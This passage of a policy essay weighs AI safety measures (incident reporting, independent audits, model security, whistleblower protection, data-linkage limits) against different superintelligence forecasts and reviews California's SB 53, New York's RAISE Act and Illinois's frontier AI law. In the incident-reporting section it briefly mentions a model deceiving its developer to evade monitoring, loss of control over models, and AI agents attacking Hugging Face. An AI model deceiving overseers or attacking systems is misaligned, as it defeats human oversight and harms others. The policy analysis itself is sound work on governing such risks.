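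In 2025 they all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI's results in mathematics this year already make that forecast look doubtful. Their policy advice still holds if the forecast is wrong. But both groups were already worried about powerful companies and unsafe AI, so their agreement doesn't show that someone like Andreessen would accept the same measures.

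The table tests five candidates against each possibility:

| Measure | Unstoppable | Preventable | Decades away | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows which safeguards fail while people can still fix them | Gives rivals shared evidence of danger | Reveals ordinary faults | Paperwork, and leaks that help attackers |
| Independent audits | Check the leading developer's safety claims | Train the inspectors that a limit would need | Check everyday safety claims | False confidence if the audit is weak |
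| Security for models | Protects a lead from theft | Stops thieves from evading a limit | Protects against crime and espionage | Slower, less open research |
| Whistleblower protection | Exposes cut corners | Exposes secret training | Exposes ordinary lawbreaking | Some false reports |
| Limits on data linkage | Leave less ready-made surveillance for whoever controls superintelligence | Same benefit if prevention fails | Protect people's privacy now | Fraud is harder to find |

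Three American states have written some or all of the first four into law. California's governor signed *SB 53* in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The three laws share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The strictest duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in one incident.

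California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York gives them 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and so does Illinois. All three states require a report within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Under all three laws, the theft of a frontier model or the loss of control over one counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even without injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents could probably have attacked Hugging Face without triggering a mandatory report. A regulator that hears mainly about disasters gets little early warning, so these laws would be much more useful if they also covered near misses.

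Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an auditor every year starting in 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, the fee can't depend on the result, and the company must publish a redacted report.

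But the auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed the law and its own plan. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53, on which the Illinois law is modelled, requires companies to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks but sets no particular standards for what they disclose. A company with a weak plan could therefore pass its audit, and because it can be fined for breaking its own promises, it has a reason to promise little. The fines are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every eleven minutes in the second quarter of 2026. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeated violations.

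Security rules have a similar weakness, since companies must describe how they protect unreleased models but don't have to meet a minimum standard. Security can also conflict with restraint, because the secrecy that helps protect a laboratory from theft makes it harder for a rival government to believe the laboratory has stopped training. Security rules should therefore allow inspections.

SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. An engineer who happened to notice a secret training run might not qualify, though general whistleblower law would still protect reports of lawbreaking. Extending the special protections to all staff and contractors would have few drawbacks.

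If superintelligence is close, the most useful provision may be a little-noticed requirement that large developers send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These reports could reveal a model that a company never plans to release, which the federal review could miss. However, the company writes the reports itself, and the public can't read them.

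All these duties depend on a computing threshold that will need regular revision. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a few models exceed it today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. More efficient training will also let some dangerous models stay below it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature doesn't have to adopt them.

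None of the three laws limits data linkage. An agency could wrongly match a million people's records without causing a catastrophe as these laws define it. Governments need separate rules on who may join which records, with court approval for sensitive searches, a log of every search, and a right for people to see and correct their files. The case for these rules doesn't depend on any forecast, because the software for linking records already exists. The rules should still allow research that doesn't identify anyone, and narrow checks for fraud. They could make a ban on AI research harder to enforce, since the easiest way to monitor thousands of researchers would be to link their travel, employment and purchase records. Governments should keep the limits even so, and write any exception narrowly.

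### Choices that remain

Robust measures can be well worth adopting without settling the main question. If they cut every loss in the first table by five points, the government would be better off whichever option it chose, but racing, restraint and near-term measures would still rank in the same order.

The clearest remaining choice is whether to subsidise frontier training or cap it. A subsidy helps if superintelligence is unstoppable and the country needs a lead, but does harm if superintelligence is preventable. A cap does the reverse. Doing neither leaves the pace to companies that have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

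Of these options, refusing a subsidy would probably do the least harm if it proved mistaken. If superintelligence is unstoppable, the country will have missed only a small addition to private investment. A mistaken cap could lose it the lead, so the case for a cap depends much more on whether rivals will accept one too. Governments can also subsidise computing without paying for frontier models. SB 53, for example, plans a public computing cluster called CalCompute to widen access for researchers, but only if the legislature funds it.

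Open-weight models raise another conflict, because the open releases that Narayanan and Kapoor favour would make superintelligence harder to prevent. A government could allow releases below some level of capability, but it would still have to choose the level.

Governments must also decide what happens when the tests are inconclusive. One rule would let training continue until somebody shows that a model is dangerous, and another would stop it until the developer shows that the model is safe. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviour. Proving danger in advance is often just as hard. For now, whether training continues would often depend on who has the burden of proof.
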